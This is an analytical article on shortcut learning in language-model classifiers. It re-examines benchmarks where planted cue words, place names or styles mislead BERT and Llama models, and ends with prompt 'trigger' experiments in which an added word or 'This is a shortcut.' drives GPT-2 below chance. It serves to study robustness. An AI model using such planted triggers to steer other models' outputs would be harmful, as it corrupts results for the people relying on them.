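Comparing the cue-kept score with the original score is even more misleading at the weaker cue strengths. At a strength of 0.8, the cue-kept score is 0.308 higher than the reversed score but 0.049 lower than the original. At 0.6, it is 0.020 lower than the original. Taken alone, these small drops from the original score would suggest that the word slightly hurts performance and is not a shortcut. The drops may occur because the cue-kept set also puts "honestly" into a third of the amusement comments and two-thirds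 of the joy comments. If BERT treats the word as a sign of excitement, it will mislabel some of these comments even though the word occurs at the intended rate.

Another possible reason is that inserting "honestly" hurts the model's performance in general. If it hurt every class equally, the effect would cancel out of the gap on Yelp, because the word appears in half of the reviews in both test sets. On GoEmotions, however, the effect would remain in the gap because more comments contain the word in the reversed set than in the other test set.

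Suppose 60% of the test comments are neutral and the other three emotions share the rest equally. The word would then appear in about 27% of the cue-kept comments and 73% of the reversed ones. If its presence lowered accuracy by ten points in every class without acting as a shortcut, a model with BERT's original accuracy of 0.885 would score 0.858 on the cue-kept set and 0.812 on the reversed set. BERT's actual scores at a cue strength of 0.6 are 0.865 and 0.810.

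General damage could therefore explain most of the smallest GoEmotions gap. It can't explain the gap at full cue strength, where the reversed score is below chance. The BERT results cover only the three cue strengths and don't include a control model trained without the link, so they don't show what causes the 0.055 gap.

### Accuracy and macro F1 give different pictures

Zhou and colleagues also report macro F1, which gives every class equal weight. The table compares the two scores for "honestly" at full strength.

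| | Yelp accuracy | Yelp macro F1 | GoEmotions accuracy | GoEmotions macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-kept | 0.634 | 0.625 | 0.914 | 0.834 |
| Original | 0.540 | 0.513 | 0.888 | 0.707 |
| Reversed | 0.364 | 0.314 | 0.203 | 0.353 |
| Cue-kept minus reversed | 0.270 | 0.310 | 0.712 | 0.481 |
| Cue-kept minus original | 0.094 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.127 |

On Yelp, where the classes are equal in size, it makes little difference whether one uses accuracy or macro F1. On GoEmotions, the gap between the cue-kept and reversed sets is 0.712 in accuracy but 0.481 in macro F1. Neutral comments account for most of the accuracy gap, but macro F1 counts them as one of four equally weighted classes.

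The small benefit from the cue, on the other hand, grows from 0.026 to 0.127. This suggests that the word mainly helped BERT with one or more of the rarer emotions, probably excitement, since every excitement comment in the cue-kept set contains it. Suppose a class had 60 comments and BERT classified 18 more of them correctly because of the word. Recall for that class would rise by 30 points, but accuracy over all 680 comments would rise by only 2.6 points. Researchers without a reversed set would therefore have been more likely to notice the shortcut using macro F1.

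The choice of metric can change which cue appears most harmful. The gap on GoEmotions is larger for "honestly" than for a cue based on formal and casual writing when measured by accuracy (0.712 against 0.588), but slightly smaller when measured by macro F1 (0.481 against 0.491). Macro F1 is the better summary if all emotions matter equally, but the gap in macro F1 has no simple maximum to divide by. Accuracy for each class would avoid both problems, since it would show directly how many neutral comments BERT mislabelled because of the word.

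### From one word to synonyms and place names

Anyone who suspected that a model relied on "honestly" could delete the word from the data, so Zhou and colleagues also tested cues that take many forms. In one design, they replaced "honestly" with a random choice from 15 phrases of similar meaning, such as "to be honest", "frankly speaking", "candidly" and "in plain terms". The probabilities stayed the same, so at full strength each phrase appeared in only about 320 of the 9,500 Yelp training reviews.

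The other design, country-and-city, opens each review with "I wrote this review in" plus a place name. Highly rated reviews usually name a country, and poorly rated ones a city. The training texts draw on 150 countries and 60 cities, and the test texts on 46 other countries and 40 other cities. The table gives accuracy with the cue kept minus accuracy with the cue reversed.

| Cue | Yelp, strength 1.0 | Yelp, 0.8 | Yelp, 0.6 | GoEmotions, 1.0 | GoEmotions, 0.8 | GoEmotions, 0.6 |
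|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 0.270 | 0.085 | 0.028 | 0.712 | 0.308 | 0.055 |
| 15 phrases | 0.187 | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.408 | 0.076 | 0.030 |
| Country or city | 0.269 | 0.081 | 0.049 | 0.578 | 0.128 | 0.053 |

Dividing the cue among 15 phrases reduces the gap but doesn't remove it. This doesn't show that BERT treats the phrases as equivalent, because the same 15 appear in training and testing and it could have learned 15 separate shortcuts. That is plausible even for fairly rare phrases, since Eshuijs and colleagues found that an actor's name in 0.1% of the training reviews had a significant effect. A better test of whether BERT groups the phrases by meaning would train it on some of them and test it on the others.

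The place names do pass a test of this kind. None of the test names appeared in BERT's fine-tuning data, yet its Yelp gap is almost the same as for "honestly". BERT must have learned something that distinguishes countries from cities. Many of the names had presumably appeared in its earlier training on general text, but their form may also have helped, since many country names end in "-ia" or "-land". A list of suspicious words from the fine-tuning data would have included none of the names that produced this gap.

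Zhou and colleagues also tested style and subject matter as cues. They used Llama 2, a large language model, to rewrite texts in formal or casual language, or in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway, and linked each style with certain labels. They added remarks about a beer's smell or appearance to reviews of how it feels in the mouth, and linked the presence or tone of those remarks with the rating. BERT's accuracy gaps ranged from 0.193 to 0.588 for the style cues and were 0.124 and 0.217 for the beer cues.

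### Checking how the word affects each rating

The gap shows that the word changes how often BERT is right, but not which rating it pushes BERT towards. To find out, Zhou and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates how much each word raises or lowers the model's score for a label. It compares the model's output with and without the word, alongside different combinations of the other words. They averaged these values over 100 Yelp test texts that contained a cue.

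| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly", cue strength 1.0 | −0.851 | −0.834 | −0.582 | 0.416 | 1.579 |
| "Honestly", cue strength 0.8 | −0.231 | −0.307 | −0.178 | 0.156 | 0.533 |
| Other words, cue strength 1.0 | −0.007 | 0.003 | 0.004 | −0.002 | −0.007 |

"Honestly" pushes BERT strongly towards five stars and away from one to three stars, which matches the link in the training data. At a cue strength of 0.8, the push towards five stars is about a third as strong and the accuracy gap shrinks by about the same factor, so two quite different measures show a similar change in the model's reliance on the word.

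The table's contrast between "honestly" and the other words does not show that "honestly" matters more to BERT than "superb" does. The other words' average effect is close to zero partly because "superb" and "awful" have opposite effects, which cancel, and because words such as "the" have little effect.

The SHAP values also don't reliably show which cue is strongest. A country name adds only 0.193 to the five-star score on average, about an eighth as much as "honestly", although the two cues have nearly equal accuracy gaps. This may be partly because a city name lowers the score by 0.111, and because several words or pieces of words can share the effect of a long name. SHAP values are estimates and can be wrong, so researchers such as Bastings and colleagues plant cues to check whether methods of this kind find them. Here SHAP supports the result from the reversed set, which doesn't depend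 on it.

### Limits and later tests

Zhou and colleagues note that their benchmark covers only sentiment and emotion classification, and that a rewritten text may no longer match its label, especially if the original review was lukewarm. They asked GPT-4 to rate how well the rewritten texts preserved the writer's attitude, and the average scores ranged from 4.04 to 5 out of 5. They consider these scores very high, but a 4 on their scale means the attitudes are only 75% similar.

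This problem affects the style cues far more than "honestly", because adding "honestly" leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Some readers might find "Honestly, the noodles were fine" less enthusiastic than "The noodles were fine", but few would think the word turns a one-star review into a five-star one.

The models are also old as of late 2026. BERT dates from 2018, and the largest models in the benchmark are versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 from 2023 and 2024, which had smaller gaps than BERT in most settings. The BERT results show clearly how an ordinary test can miss a shortcut, but the size of BERT's gaps is weak evidence about current models.

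Later work has reused parts of the benchmark, mostly to test remedies. In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2024) tested a way of retraining BERT's last layer on the Shakespeare and Hemingway reviews and the beer reviews. They did not use the "honestly" texts. In *Models Know Their Shortcuts*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a model after training without access to its training data. Their test sets include "Yelp-ST" and "GoEmo-ST", whose names match the benchmark's abbreviation for a single-term cue.

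Other papers have tested new cues and kinds of model. *LoRA Users Beware* (2025) found that one label-linked word or word piece per text could dominate the predictions of models from three families after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of added parameters. *Generative vs Discriminative* (2026) examined the common belief that classifiers built on text-generating models are less prone to shortcuts than classifiers like BERT. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) applied the approach to grading mathematics, with a planted sentence such as "I think this solution is correct" as the cue. Unlike "honestly", such a sentence states an opinion about the right answer, so a model that follows it may be deferring to the user as well as relying on a spurious correlation in its training data.

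## Differences between runs, models and training methods

Each gap in the benchmark is an average over a few training runs, so new runs would give a somewhat different figure. Zhou and colleagues compared BERT with three Llama models and three training methods meant to prevent shortcuts. Most of the Llama gaps are smaller than BERT's, but some vary so much between runs that it's unclear which Llama model relies least on the cue. Some of the training methods' small gaps come from poor scores on both test sets.

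### The variance of the gap

Zhou and colleagues report the variance of the gap across runs as VAR(Δ). This is the sum of the squared differences between each run's gap and the average gap, divided by one less than the number of runs. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the gap.

Let K be a run's accuracy on the cue-kept set and R its accuracy on the reversed set. The variance of the gap is then

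Var(K − R) = Var(K) + Var(R) − 2 Cov(K, R)

The last term is the *covariance*, which is positive if runs with a high K tend to have a high R, and negative if they tend to have a low R. If a run's K is k above average and its R is r above average, its gap is k − r above average. The formula comes from squaring this difference, since (k − r)² = k² + r² − 2kr.

Here is an invented example with five runs.

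| Run | Cue-kept | Reversed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Variance | 0.00025 | 0.00200 | 0.00365 |

The runs that score highest on the cue-kept set score lowest on the reversed set, as expected if the runs differ mainly in how much they rely on the cue. The covariance is −0.0007, so the variance of the gap is 0.00025 + 0.00200 + 0.00140 = 0.00365. Leaving out the covariance would give a standard deviation of 0.047 instead of 0.060.

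The covariance could also be positive, for instance if some runs do better than others on the whole task. The gap would then vary less than the sum of the two variances suggests. Researchers can't tell which case applies from the average scores and their separate variances, so they need to score every run on both test sets and calculate its gap before averaging.

Research on other tasks gives no reason to assume that the original and anti-shortcut scores rise and fall together. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a finding by Jordan that seeds which did better on one set of test data did hardly any better on a second, with a correlation of only 3.1%. The same paper reports that certified robustness, the share of inputs for which small changes provably do not alter the model's answer, had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points over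 ten seeds. In earlier work on a different image model, ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points over 50 seeds. The gap between the original and anti-shortcut scores may therefore vary even when accuracy on ordinary test data is stable.

### Three sources of noise

If researchers repeated the experiment, a gap might change because they used a different training seed, put the cue in different texts, or drew a different set of test texts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from the choice of test questions "data noise" and counts training seeds under "prediction noise". Retraining a model and scoring it on the same questions reveals only prediction noise, and VAR(Δ) has the same limitation.

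The GoEmotions test set has only 680 comments, so data noise matters. At the weakest cue strength, BERT scored 0.865 on the cue-kept comments and 0.810 on the reversed ones, a gap of 0.055. The *standard error* of a result is its standard deviation over many repeated samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy s on n questions as √(s(1 − s)/n). For these two scores it is 0.013 and 0.015. If the two sets contained unrelated comments, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.013² + 0.015²), or 0.020, and the 95% margin would be 1.96 times that, about 0.039.

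But the two sets contain the same comments, so comparing them comment by comment is better. Let b be the share of comments that BERT gets right only in the cue-kept version, and c the share it gets right only in the reversed version. The gap is b − c, and its variance per comment is b + c − (b − c)². If b is 0.055 and c is zero, the margin of error shrinks to 0.017. If b is 0.105 and c is 0.050, the gap is the same but the margin is 0.029. Readers can't work out b and c from average scores, so the researchers have to calculate the margin themselves.

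Miller recommends the same paired comparison for two models that answer the same questions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) proves that, with human scores alone, the variance of an unpaired comparison is 2Cov/L larger than that of a paired one, where L is the number of items. In Wang's example of a 164-problem programming test, two models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. A paired comparison needs about 8 points, or 2 to 4 if the researchers also average over repeated answers.

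The random placement of the cue adds less noise. In GoEmotions, it affects only the amusement and joy comments, which make up at most 43% of the set. Even if the cue changed BERT's result on all of them, random placement would give the gap a standard deviation of about 0.017. The corresponding upper limit for the 10,000 Yelp reviews is 0.005. VAR(Δ) includes this noise only if researchers place the cue again for each run instead of reusing the same texts.

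The 3,400 answers from five runs on 680 comments are not independent results. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers to the same questions, because a comment that is hard for one run is probably hard for the others too.

### What the printed variances mean

Zhou and colleagues round the variances to three decimal places, so ".000" means a variance below 0.0005, or a standard deviation below about 0.022. A variance of ".001" means a standard deviation between about 0.022 and 0.039. Scores can therefore vary by about two percentage points between runs even when the reported variance is ".000".

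This matters for small gaps. A *95% confidence interval* is calculated so that, if the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. For five runs, it extends 2.78 × SD/√5 on either side of the average gap, where SD is the standard deviation. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. BERT's smallest gap for "honestly" on Yelp is 0.028, with a variance of ".000", which is consistent with a standard deviation of 0.005 or one just under 0.022. The interval is 0.022 to 0.034 in the first case and roughly 0 to 0.056 in the second, where the gap might be only noise. At full cue strength, the gap of 0.270 is clearly above zero in either case.

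Llama2-13b had the largest variance in the accuracy tables, 0.064, with "honestly" in the GoEmotions comments. Its average gap there was 0.207, smaller than the standard deviation of 0.25. If there were five runs, the 95% interval for the average gap would be −0.11 to 0.52, which includes both no reliance on the word and a gap of over 50 percentage points.

The average may not describe a typical run. Four runs with a gap of 0.094 and one with a gap of 0.660 would give the same average and variance, but so would many other combinations, including five more evenly spread gaps. In the first case, the model usually relies very little on "honestly" but occasionally relies on it heavily, and the interval's assumption that gaps follow a bell curve would be false. Printing the five gaps would show which pattern occurred.

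Zhou and colleagues used five runs per setting for BERT and for one of the robust methods, but they do not report how many they used for the Llama models. With only three runs, the interval for Llama2-13b would be −0.42 to 0.84, which is too wide to be of much use. With place names as the cue in Yelp reviews, Llama2-13b had a macro F1 gap of 0.069 and a variance of 0.001. This gap would be significant at the 5% level in a paired t-test on four or five runs, but they did not mark it as significant, so they may have used fewer than four runs or a different test.

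Variation on this scale is not unusual after fine-tuning. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports training RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, ten times on each of several datasets, with the data splits held fixed. On one dataset, accuracy averaged 0.697 with a standard deviation of 0.139. On another, the standard deviation was only 0.022 for accuracy but 0.256 for recall. In one run, the model identified none of the positive texts.

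Results for larger models also vary between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of a model with 35 billion parameters differed by up to 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model got a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports averages over three runs per setting and notes that three are too few to establish statistical significance.

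### An impossible result for Llama2-13b

For "honestly" in Yelp reviews at full strength, the preprint reports Llama2-13b accuracies of 0.727 on the cue-kept set, 0.176 on the original set and 0.169 on the reversed set. The gap of 0.557 between the cue-kept and reversed sets would be about twice BERT's. The preprint lists the variance as "#DIV/0!", the spreadsheet error for division by zero.

These three accuracies can't describe the same model. Half of the cue-kept reviews contain "honestly", and getting all of those right would add 0.5 to the model's accuracy. The other half are unchanged from the original set, where the model got only 17.6% of all reviews right. Even if all those correct answers were in the unchanged half, they would add only 0.176, so the accuracy on the cue-kept set can't be higher than 0.676.

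The printed figure is 0.051 above this limit, which is about 510 of the 10,000 reviews. Random placement could shift the limit by only a few tenths of a percentage point. The researchers also deleted "honestly" wherever reviewers had used it, so the otherwise unaltered half differs slightly from the original. But this could explain the excess only if at least one in ten reviews in that half had contained the word, which seems far too many.

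The reversed score lowers the limit further, to about 0.63. The model could reach 0.676 only if it correctly classified every two-, three- and four-star review containing "honestly", but many of these reviews are also in the reversed set, where it classified only 16.9% correctly.

A single run would explain the variance error, because the formula divides by the number of runs minus one. It would not explain the contradiction, because the limit applies to every run and to any average over the same runs. The scores must therefore come from different runs, or there is a mistake in the scoring or copying. Both low scores are below the 20% that guessing would give, so the model's answers in those tests may often have been unreadable. At a cue strength of 0.8, the table has the same variance error but plausible accuracies of 0.712, 0.686 and 0.672.

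The 0.557 gap should therefore not count as evidence that Llama2-13b relies on "honestly". Anyone citing the gap should first check the version Zhou and colleagues published in *Findings of EMNLP 2024*.

The preprint's tables have other errors too. BERT's original accuracy on GoEmotions with the 15 phrases is listed as ".000" at the two weaker cue strengths. These values are evidently missing, since BERT scored 0.866 and 0.875 on the cue-kept sets. Llama3-8b's original accuracies for "honestly" in GoEmotions are 0.703, 0.704 and 0.694, identical to its macro F1 scores in the next table, so someone probably copied one set of figures into both.

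The Llama models' macro F1 scores on Yelp are also suspect. Llama2-7b has an accuracy of 0.719 on the cue-kept set for "honestly" but a macro F1 of 0.514. With five equally common ratings, an accuracy of 0.719 implies a macro F1 of at least about 0.63, however the errors are distributed. The researchers read each rating from text that the model generated, so their program may have counted invalid answers as extra classes with an F1 of zero. Two such classes would reduce a macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.51. This would not affect accuracy, which is therefore the safer measure for comparing the Llama models with BERT.

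### The Llama models compared with BERT

The table gives accuracy with "honestly" at full strength, leaving out the impossible Yelp result.

| Model | Yelp cue-kept | Yelp reversed | Yelp gap | GoEmotions cue-kept | GoEmotions reversed | GoEmotions gap | SD of GoEmotions gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.634 | 0.364 | 0.270 | 0.914 | 0.203 | 0.712 | under 0.022 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.719 | 0.673 | 0.046 | 0.868 | 0.379 | 0.489 | 0.10 |
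| Llama2-13b | – | – | – | 0.761 | 0.553 | 0.207 | 0.25 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.726 | 0.670 | 0.055 | 0.839 | 0.493 | 0.346 | 0.12 |

On Yelp, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b clearly do better than BERT. Their gaps are about a fifth as large, and their accuracy on the reversed reviews is roughly 30 percentage points higher. They are also more accurate on the cue-kept set, so their smaller gaps do not come from lower accuracy there.

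Comparisons between models on GoEmotions have to account for variation between runs. Different models have separate training runs, so their gaps have no covariance and the variances add. If each model had five runs, the 95% interval for the difference between BERT's gap and Llama2-7b's would be about 0.09 to 0.36, and for BERT and Llama2-13b it would be 0.19 to 0.82. Llama2-13b's gap is therefore distinguishable from BERT's, even though it isn't distinguishable from zero.

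The same calculation shows no clear difference between the Llama models. The interval for the difference between Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b is −0.02 to 0.31, and for Llama2-7b and Llama2-13b it is −0.03 to 0.59. The variation is too great to tell whether the larger Llama 2 model relies less on the word, as the falling averages in the table might suggest. These results therefore can't confirm or refute the claim, made about cues in prompts, that larger models rely more on trigger words.

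The Llama models' advantage over BERT depends on the cue. At a strength of 0.8, Llama2-7b's gap for "honestly" in GoEmotions is 0.349 (standard deviation 0.15), slightly above BERT's 0.308. When the cue is a country or city, Llama3-8b classifies 88.1% of comments correctly with the cue kept and 87.3% with it reversed, while BERT's accuracy falls from 91.5% to 33.7%. But when the cue is the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, Llama3-8b falls from 74.8% to 17.6%, and BERT falls from 73.7% to 18.7%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better models may pick up subtle features more easily, which could make them more vulnerable to subtle cues.

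It is also unclear why the Llama models usually do better. They are much larger than BERT and were pre-trained on more text. The researchers fine-tuned them with QLoRA, a variant of LoRA, and made only 4 passes through the GoEmotions data, compared with 15 for BERT. The Llama models also write out a rating, while BERT chooses from a fixed list. Any of these differences could affect how strongly a model learns the cue. *Generative vs Discriminative* similarly criticises earlier comparisons of generative and ordinary classifiers because they often changed the architecture along with the type of classifier.

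*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) found that the stronger of two fake-news detectors also had the larger drop in performance on new topics. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, did better on a random test set than a simple model based on word counts. But on articles about topics absent from training, DistilBERT lost 12.9 points of average precision, which measures how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones, while the simpler model lost 5.2 points.

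### Methods designed to resist shortcuts

Zhou and colleagues also tested three training methods that aim to make classifiers more robust:

- A2R makes a model select sentences from the text and base its label on them.
- CR, short for causal rationalization, also selects part of the text, but tries to find the part that actually determines the label.
- AFR first fine-tunes BERT until it overfits, then retrains its last layer with more weight on examples from groups that are rare in the training data.

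The benchmark has 12 combinations of dataset and cue. The table shows how many of them each method was more accurate on than ordinary BERT at full cue strength, by any margin. Llama3-8b is included for comparison.

| | Smaller gap than BERT | Higher reversed accuracy | Higher cue-kept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2R | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| CR | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| AFR | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
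| Llama3-8b | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

A2R has a smaller gap than BERT in nine cases, but in four of those it also gets fewer reversed texts right. With the 15 phrases in GoEmotions, for example, A2R's gap is 0.232 and BERT's is 0.408, but BERT is more accurate on both the cue-kept comments (0.910 against 0.665) and the reversed ones (0.502 against 0.434). A2R's gap is smaller only because it does much worse on the cue-kept comments, so someone who looked only at gaps would choose the less accurate model.

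A2R's best result is on the country-and-city cue in Yelp reviews.

| Model | Cue-kept accuracy | Reversed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2R | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.004 |
| BERT | 0.650 | 0.381 | 0.269 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.713 | 0.692 | 0.021 |

Macro F1 is similar on the cue-kept and reversed reviews for A2R (0.505 and 0.501), but falls from 0.652 to 0.318 for BERT, much as accuracy does. A2R does better than BERT when the place names mislead. But on an equal mixture of cue-kept and reversed reviews, BERT would be slightly more accurate, at 51.6% against 50.3%. A2R would be more accurate only if more than about 55% of the reviews came from the reversed set. Llama3-8b has a gap five times as large as A2R's, but its accuracy is about 20 percentage points higher on both sets.

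Ignoring the cue probably doesn't fully explain A2R's low accuracy on Yelp. Even when the cue, "honestly", is at its weakest, A2R classifies only 50.2% of the original reviews correctly, compared with 61.0% for BERT. Model size may be partly responsible, since the A2R model has about 2 million parameters and BERT has 110 million.

How A2R selects sentences may explain which cues it resists. The place name has its own sentence, which the model can leave out without losing evidence about the rating. "Honestly" is often in a sentence that also contains useful words, and A2R's gap for that cue is 0.097. A writing style affects the whole text, so no selection of sentences can avoid it. With the styles of Shakespeare and Hemingway in Yelp reviews, A2R has a gap of 0.326, larger than BERT's 0.271.

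CR gives the clearest improvement of the three. With the same two styles in GoEmotions, it gets 73.5% of the cue-kept comments right, nearly the same as BERT, and 54.7% of the reversed ones, compared with BERT's 18.7%. Its gap is 0.188, with a standard deviation of 0.09 over five runs, so the difference from BERT's 0.550 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But CR can also lower accuracy on the original comments. With "honestly" in GoEmotions, it gets 41.6% of the reversed comments right, compared with BERT's 20.3%, but only 50.1% of the original ones, compared with BERT's 88.8%.

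*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) studies how methods that select part of a text can add spurious correlations to data that had none. If the part of the model that selects words happens to choose different irrelevant words for different labels, the part that predicts the label can learn to rely on that choice. Test sets that vary only a planted cue would not detect this reliance.

AFR barely helps with "honestly". Its gap is 0.272 on Yelp and 0.695 on GoEmotions, almost the same as BERT's. This may be because AFR needs counterexamples to give more weight to, and no neutral training comment contains "honestly". With the 15 phrases in GoEmotions, AFR's gap is 0.649, much larger than BERT's 0.408. If AFR also had five runs, the variances of 0.003 and 0.005 are too small for variation between runs to explain that difference.

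### What researchers should report

Researchers should report the cue-kept, original and reversed scores for every setting, with the reversed accuracy next to the gap. The gap alone doesn't show whether a method made the model better at handling misleading cues or just worse at everything else. Readers can also use the three scores to check the results, as the Llama2-13b entry shows.

Researchers should also state the number of runs and give a 95% interval for the gap, or for the difference between two gaps if they claim that one model is more robust. Miller suggests a table with the difference between two models' scores, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the scores. The same format would suit a comparison of two test sets, as long as it is clear whether the interval covers variation between runs, between test texts or both.

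Listing every result is simplest when there are only a few runs. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) does this for GPT-2 after fine-tuning on texts that changed how often certain verbs appeared in certain constructions. The paper lists the change in the model's preference for each of five seeds. The change ranges from +0.66 to +0.84 when the training data strengthened a pattern, from −0.35 to −0.24 when the data reversed it, and from −0.02 to +0.06 in the control condition. Readers can see from the list that the three ranges do not overlap.

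Five runs are enough for effects as consistent as these, but not for a gap as variable as Llama2-13b's. At a standard deviation of 0.25, estimating the average gap to within 10 percentage points would take about 27 runs. If that many runs of a large model cost too much, researchers can report the individual gaps without ranking the models.

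## Trigger words placed in prompts

A model can pick up a shortcut from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without further training. Tang and colleagues tested this by adding an irrelevant word or sentence to the examples with one label, and then to test reviews with the other label. With the added text, GPT2-large classified only 22% of one set of film reviews correctly. The experiment gives good evidence that some models rely on the added text, but much weaker evidence for the paper's best-known claim, that larger models rely on it more.

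### How the test works

Tang and colleagues call their planted cue a *trigger*, and the test has three steps:

1. Choose a trigger and a target label, such as "positive".
2. Add the trigger to every example in the prompt that has the target label.
3. Add the same trigger to test texts whose correct label is not the target.

Suppose a prompt contains two positive reviews that end with "This is a shortcut." and two negative reviews that don't. A rule based on either the writer's opinion or the added sentence would label these examples correctly, but the two rules produce different labels for a new review such as "The plot is a mess. This is a shortcut."

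Tang and colleagues tested two sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and four sizes of OPT (2022), the latter ranging from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They used two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and MR, and one set of product reviews, CR. In the main experiments, each prompt had four examples, and the trigger came at the end of the text. One trigger was the sentence "This is a shortcut." The other was a single word, which the paper gives as "Water" in one place and "movie" in another. The difference matters because "movie" is already common in both positive and negative film reviews, so its link with the target label would be less clear.

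The accuracy of in-context learning depends heavily on which examples are in the prompt. Tang and colleagues therefore ranked their prompts by accuracy on validation data, kept the ten best for each dataset and averaged the results. These ten prompts take the place of repeated training runs. The paper does not report how much results varied between them, so readers can't tell whether a difference of a few points between two models is larger than the difference between two prompts.

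### Falling below chance

The table shows the accuracy of the two GPT-2 models, in percent. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Model | Dataset | Original | Reversed, word | Reversed, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-base | SST-2 | 50.21 | 50.00 | 46.11 |
| GPT2-base | MR | 50.82 | 49.93 | 42.63 |
| GPT2-base | CR | 52.38 | 50.35 | 9.86 |
| GPT2-large | SST-2 | 63.32 | 12.20 | 15.24 |
| GPT2-large | MR | 63.46 | 22.01 | 10.73 |
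| GPT2-large | CR | 60.04 | 51.48 | 10.39 |

With the word trigger, GPT2-large's score falls from 60.04% to 51.48% on CR and from 63.46% to 22.01% on MR. The CR drop is hard to interpret because the model would score close to 50% whether it sometimes followed the trigger or just guessed more often.

GPT2-large misclassified nearly four in five MR reviews, which guessing can't explain. Something must have led it to the wrong label, and the trigger is the obvious candidate. This argument assumes that the test set has equal numbers of both classes, which is doubtful here.

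The OPT models were much better at the task and less affected by the word. All four got at least 66% of the reversed reviews right in each dataset. The sentence usually had a stronger effect than the word, and on CR it lowered the accuracy of three of the four OPT models to between 31% and 40%.

### Adding the trigger in only one place

Tang and colleagues calculate each drop as the original score minus the reversed score, so it includes any disruption from the inserted text as well as reliance on it. The original score comes from ordinary prompts and unaltered reviews, while the reversed score comes from prompts and reviews that both contain the trigger. The researchers therefore ran two controls, one with the trigger only in the prompts and one with it only in the reviews.

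| Trigger in the prompt | Trigger in the test text | Change in accuracy on the sentiment sets, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −4.92 to +6.44 |
| No | Yes | Less than 4 either way |
| Yes | Yes | −0.21 to −58.56 |

Placing the trigger "This is a shortcut." only in the prompt let the researchers check whether it made the examples harder to learn from. If it did, accuracy would fall on unaltered reviews too, but accuracy changed little. The paper puts all the differences below 5%, although its table includes one of 6.44 points. That difference is an increase, so it doesn't suggest that the trigger made the examples harder to learn from.

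Putting the trigger only in the test text let the researchers check whether it made reviews harder to classify or already suggested the target label. The paper reports this result in one sentence and doesn't give separate scores for each model.

Large drops occurred only when the trigger was in both the prompt and the test text, as one would expect if the models learned the link from the prompt. For example, OPT-13B lost 20.63 points on SST-2 when the word trigger was in both. It lost 1.56 points when the trigger was only in the prompt and less than 4 when it was only in the test text, so at least 15 points of the drop came from the combination.

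### Which reviews are in the reversed set

Tang and colleagues added the trigger to every test text whose label differed from the target. They do not say whether they left the texts with the target label unaltered in the reversed set, but their scores suggest that they didn't.

If half the reviews in MR are positive and half are negative, GPT2-large's reversed score with the sentence trigger in its prompts is too low for unaltered reviews with the target label to have made up half of the reversed set. With that trigger, the model got 67.80% of the unaltered reviews right. This is the average of its accuracy on the two classes, and neither can exceed 100%, so each must be at least 2 × 67.80 − 100 = 35.6%. Unaltered reviews with the target label would then have contributed at least 17.8 points to the reversed score, but that score was 10.73%. Both of GPT2-large's reversed scores on SST-2 are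 also too low for such a mix, if SST-2 is balanced too.

The reversed set therefore probably contained only reviews without the target label, such as negative reviews when the target was "positive". If so, the original score is an average over both classes, while the reversed score covers only one. A model that leaned towards "positive" would do worse on the negative reviews even without a trigger, and the drop would include that difference. A score of 22% would also be less remarkable, because a model that called every review positive would score 0%.

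The same arithmetic gives the minimum share of each drop that comes from the trigger in the test text. GPT2-large correctly classified at least 35.6% of the unaltered MR reviews in each class, but only 10.73% of the reviews with the sentence trigger. So at least about 25 points of its 52.73-point drop come from the trigger sentence in the test text. For the word trigger on MR, the minimum is only 10 of 41.45 points.

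These are minimum figures, and the real effects are probably larger. A prompt with the trigger only in its positive examples should, if anything, make a model more likely to call a review without the trigger negative, which would improve its accuracy on unaltered negative reviews. The small change when the trigger was only in the test text also suggests that the models didn't strongly favour the target label with ordinary prompts, provided the researchers used the same one-sided set for that control.

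Class mix matters less for accurate models, which have little room to favour one label. With the word trigger in its prompts, OPT-13B classified 94.47% of the unaltered SST-2 reviews correctly, which means it got at least 88.9% of each class right. A change in class mix alone therefore couldn't have lowered its accuracy below 88.9%, but it scored 75.40% on the reversed set. At least 13.5 points of its 20.63-point delta must come from the trigger in the test text. This delta is smaller than GPT2-large's, but more of it can be attributed to the trigger with certainty.

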